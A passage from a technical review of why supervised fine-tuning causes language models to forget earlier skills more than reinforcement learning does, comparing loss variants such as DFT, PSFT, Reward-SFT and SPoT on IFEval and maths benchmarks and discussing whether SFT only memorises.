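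PSFT has to update its denominator during training for the model to learn much. When Zhu and colleagues kept the copy that supplies the denominator frozen at the starting model, the IFEval score rose to 76.46, but the AIME 2024 score reached only 13.02. A short phase of ordinary SFT before PSFT instead improved maths slightly and lowered IFEval to 55.07. PSFT's protection thus depends on limiting change from the beginning of training.

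The effects of the initial fine-tuning also persisted through later training. After the same reinforcement learning in maths, the model that started with SFT scored 53.89 on IFEval, and the one that started with PSFT scored 73.73.

Qin and Springenberg derived importance-weighted SFT from the lower bound on reward. Zhu and colleagues tested a version that uses the frozen starting model's probability as the denominator of each token's weight and keeps that weight between 0.2 and 1.8. As a demonstrated token becomes more probable, its weight can rise to nearly twice its weight in SFT. The larger weight pushes the model further from its starting point, which is consistent with the large drop on IFEval.

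The result for DFT fits less well with the idea that improbable tokens cause forgetting. DFT gives those tokens the least influence of any method in the table, yet it lost 27 points on IFEval and learned no maths. Diao and colleagues likewise found that DFT caused more forgetting than SFT in two of three instruction-tuned models. Giving atypical tokens a small weight is evidently not enough to preserve old abilities, and the sharpening that DFT causes may damage them. But Zhu and colleagues report only one setting each for DFT and importance-weighted SFT. SFT improved at a lower learning rate, so other settings could change the results for these methods considerably.

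### Bringing the data closer to the model

Another way to separate the causes is to keep the SFT loss and change the source of the demonstrations. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which SFT caused less forgetting when the data was approximately on-policy, meaning that it came from the model itself or closely resembled what the model would write.

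In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) produced text of this kind by correcting the model's mistakes. They sampled wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to fix only the faulty steps and keep the original style. They discarded any correction that changed too much of the text, which left about 4,000 pairs of wrong and corrected solutions. This helps with hard problems because the model learns from a correct solution it might never have sampled.

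They compared these corrections with Gemini's own solutions and with correct answers by Qwen3-8B, then tried several losses on the corrected solutions:

| Training text | Loss | Maths average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| Gemini's solutions | SFT | 41.0 | 79.6 |
| Model's own correct answers | SFT | 47.3 | 81.5 |
| Corrected solutions | SFT | 50.5 | 80.0 |
| Corrected solutions | DFT | 48.8 | 79.5 |
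| Corrected solutions | Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 83.7 |
| Wrong and corrected pairs | DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| Wrong and corrected pairs | SPoT | 52.1 | 84.8 |

With the SFT loss, training on text closer to what the model would write itself caused less forgetting. The differences are small here but clearer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose IFEval score fell by 11.5 points with Gemini's solutions, 5.0 with corrected solutions and 2.4 with its own. This agrees with the results for on-policy data in *RL's Razor*. But training on its own answers taught Qwen3-8B almost no new mathematics.

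Lin and Han conclude that keeping training data close to the model's own outputs isn't enough to prevent forgetting, because SFT lowered IFEval scores even when the model trained on its own answers. But reinforcement learning also caused some forgetting in their experiments. GRPO lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score by 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for SFT on the model's own correct answers. The model learned far more from GRPO, however, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 22.0 to 36.3.

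### An objective that stops by itself

The Reward-SFT loss isolates the objective, because it uses the same corrected solutions as SFT and no wrong answers. It borrows an implicit reward from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

$$\rho = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Reward-SFT}} = -\log \sigma(\rho)$$

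Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta(1-\sigma(\rho))$. At the start $\rho$ is zero, so $1-\sigma(\rho)$ is 0.5. As the solution becomes more probable than it was under the starting model, $1-\sigma(\rho)$ shrinks towards zero. Lin and Han give the example of $\rho = 10$, where it is about 0.00005. With $\beta = 0.1$, a solution of 1,000 tokens reaches $\rho = 10$ when each token has become only about 10% more probable.

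Importance-weighted SFT and Reward-SFT both use the ratio to the frozen starting model, but importance weighting increases a solution's influence as the ratio grows, while Reward-SFT reduces it until training on that solution effectively stops. Given this difference, their opposite results on IFEval are expected, though the results come from different experiments.

Reward-SFT preserved the IFEval score, which Lin and Han take as evidence that the objective itself prevents forgetting. But it also learned nothing useful in maths, where it scored below the untrained model. Ordinary SFT forgot more the longer it ran, so a loss that stops early should cause less forgetting for that reason alone.

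Their full method, SPoT, is more convincing because it improved both scores. It raises the implicit reward of the corrected solution and lowers that of the wrong one, with a moving threshold between them. The two solutions are identical up to the first correction, so the upward and downward pushes on this shared text largely cancel, and the update concentrates on the text that differs. SPoT adds both wrong answers and the implicit reward, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters. DPO also had both but gained almost nothing in maths, so the exact form of the loss affects learning.

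### Does SFT only memorise?

Researchers also disagree about whether training on one kind of problem helps with others. Chu and colleagues (2025) popularised the slogan that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. According to Liang and colleagues, Chu and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning performed better than those trained with SFT when the rules of a task or the appearance of its images changed.

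Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that comparisons of reinforcement learning with SFT give SFT too little data. GRPO commonly trains on eight answers per problem, while SFT often gets one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve sets of tasks in other areas. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse than reinforcement learning, both with answers from the larger model Qwen3-14B and with answers from the model that reinforcement learning had produced. Of the two sources, the model produced by reinforcement learning gave better results.

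Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT dataset. With about 39,000 correct answers, the number seen during reinforcement learning, SFT performed almost as well as reinforcement learning on the other tasks. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, so that the dataset matched the total number of answers seen during reinforcement learning, closed the remaining gap. This is surprising because SFT copies wrong answers with full weight. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers contain many correct intermediate steps.

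With the larger dataset, the best mixture beat reinforcement learning on the other tasks, but 90% of the mixture came from the model that reinforcement learning had trained on the same problems. The result shows that SFT can pass on an ability to generalise, but not that SFT could have produced that ability without reinforcement learning. The similar experiment in *RL's Razor* showed that SFT can also pass on an ability to retain old skills.

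Answer format may also explain some of the measured generalisation. On MMLU-Pro, the model scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after SFT on the small Qwen3-14B dataset. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score around 10%. A score of 1.1% almost certainly means the grading software couldn't find an answer in most of the outputs.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to its coverage of rare solution methods. They used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each solution, yielding 138 methods in total, and counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and more successfully on MMLU-Pro.

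This is plausible, but part of the finding follows automatically from the threshold. A method that appears in one solution in a thousand occurs about 15 times in a dataset of 15,000 and 138 times in one of 138,000. An experimenter could isolate the effect of coverage by removing the rare methods from a large dataset and replacing them with more examples of common ones. If coverage matters, weighting by probability would be harmful here, because it reduces the influence of the steps that make a rare method unusual.

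Hou and colleagues also prove, for a one-layer transformer with $K$ correct answers to each question, that reinforcement learning generalises to all of them. SFT generalises if the needed answer makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training data, and gets at most half of the new questions right if that answer makes up less than $1/K$. The reinforcement learning result depends on all the correct answers starting with similar probabilities, so that the policy samples and learns them about equally. A pretrained model usually favours some methods over others, and reinforcement learning then tends to widen the gap, an effect of importance weighting that the theorem doesn't cover.

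### A case with an exact solution

Liang and colleagues ask how training on correct demonstrations can make a model get something wrong that it previously got right. They study a model that outputs one token from two groups. Tokens in the same group share a meaning, as "4" and "four" do, and the prompt determines which meaning is right. Every task follows the same rule, but the prompts differ, and each task's teacher uses particular wordings more often than others.

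They split each update into a push on meaning and a push on style. If $P$ is the total probability of the tokens with the right meaning, the push on meaning in reinforcement learning is exactly $P$ times the push in SFT. $P$ is therefore a probability weight that applies to the whole group of correct tokens. The methods differ completely on style. If the model starts with no preference among wordings, SFT learns the teacher's preference, while reinforcement learning creates none because every correct wording earns the same reward.

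That preference can cause errors. Suppose the teacher for a new task always writes "Yes" when the answer is yes, but alternates between "No" and "Nope" when it is no. SFT then associates typical features of the new prompts with "Yes", while the training signal for a negative answer is split between two words. On a borderline prompt with those features, "Yes" can become the most probable token even though the answer is no. Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SFT makes such errors on both the old and new tasks for a period of training, while reinforcement learning makes none.

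In their model, the gap disappears if the teacher uses all wordings equally, if the prompts have no shared features that differ from task to task, or if training continues long enough. Reinforcement learning leaves wording preferences at zero in that model, but real models already prefer some wordings, and reinforcement learning would strengthen those preferences.

The same model also shows why DFT may fail to prevent forgetting. Suppose the right meaning has a probability of 0.6, divided equally among six wordings. Each demonstrated token then has a probability of 0.1, and DFT multiplies the whole SFT update by 0.1.

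| Method | Push on meaning, relative to SFT | Push on style, relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0 |

DFT learns more slowly but picks up just as much style for each unit of meaning. As the wording the teacher uses most becomes more probable, DFT gives it more weight, which makes the imbalance worse.

### How much does the weighting explain?

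In the experiments, the two ways of weighting by probability affected forgetting differently. When the weight comes from sampling, it appears to account for much of the difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and SFT. SFT on the model's own correct answers uses no negative examples or explicit ratio, yet in *RL's Razor* it behaved like GRPO as long as the samples came from the current model. Multiplying the loss on someone else's demonstrations by the model's probabilities has not shown a similar benefit, and it often made forgetting worse in the comparisons with instruction-tuned models.

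Sampling answers from the model changes the training text as well as the weighting, while a multiplier can only shrink the updates from a teacher's text. The model's own answers contain its usual wordings in their usual proportions, and each token follows text that the model wrote itself. So even the on-policy experiments don't measure the effect of weighting alone.

Closeness to the starting model is the explanation with the strongest experimental support, because Shenfeld and colleagues varied it directly through their choice of labels, though only in the small image task. The evidence for clipping and for Reward-SFT is still confounded by how much the models learned. Reward variance has little support beyond the theorem.

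A cleaner test of importance weighting would use demonstrations from an open model whose token probabilities are known, as PEAR did. Experimenters could train on identical text using weights of one, DFT's weights and the true importance ratio, trying several learning rates for each. They could then compare forgetting among models that had reached the same accuracy on the new task. Repeating the experiment with answers from the model being trained would show how much the source of the text also affects forgetting.
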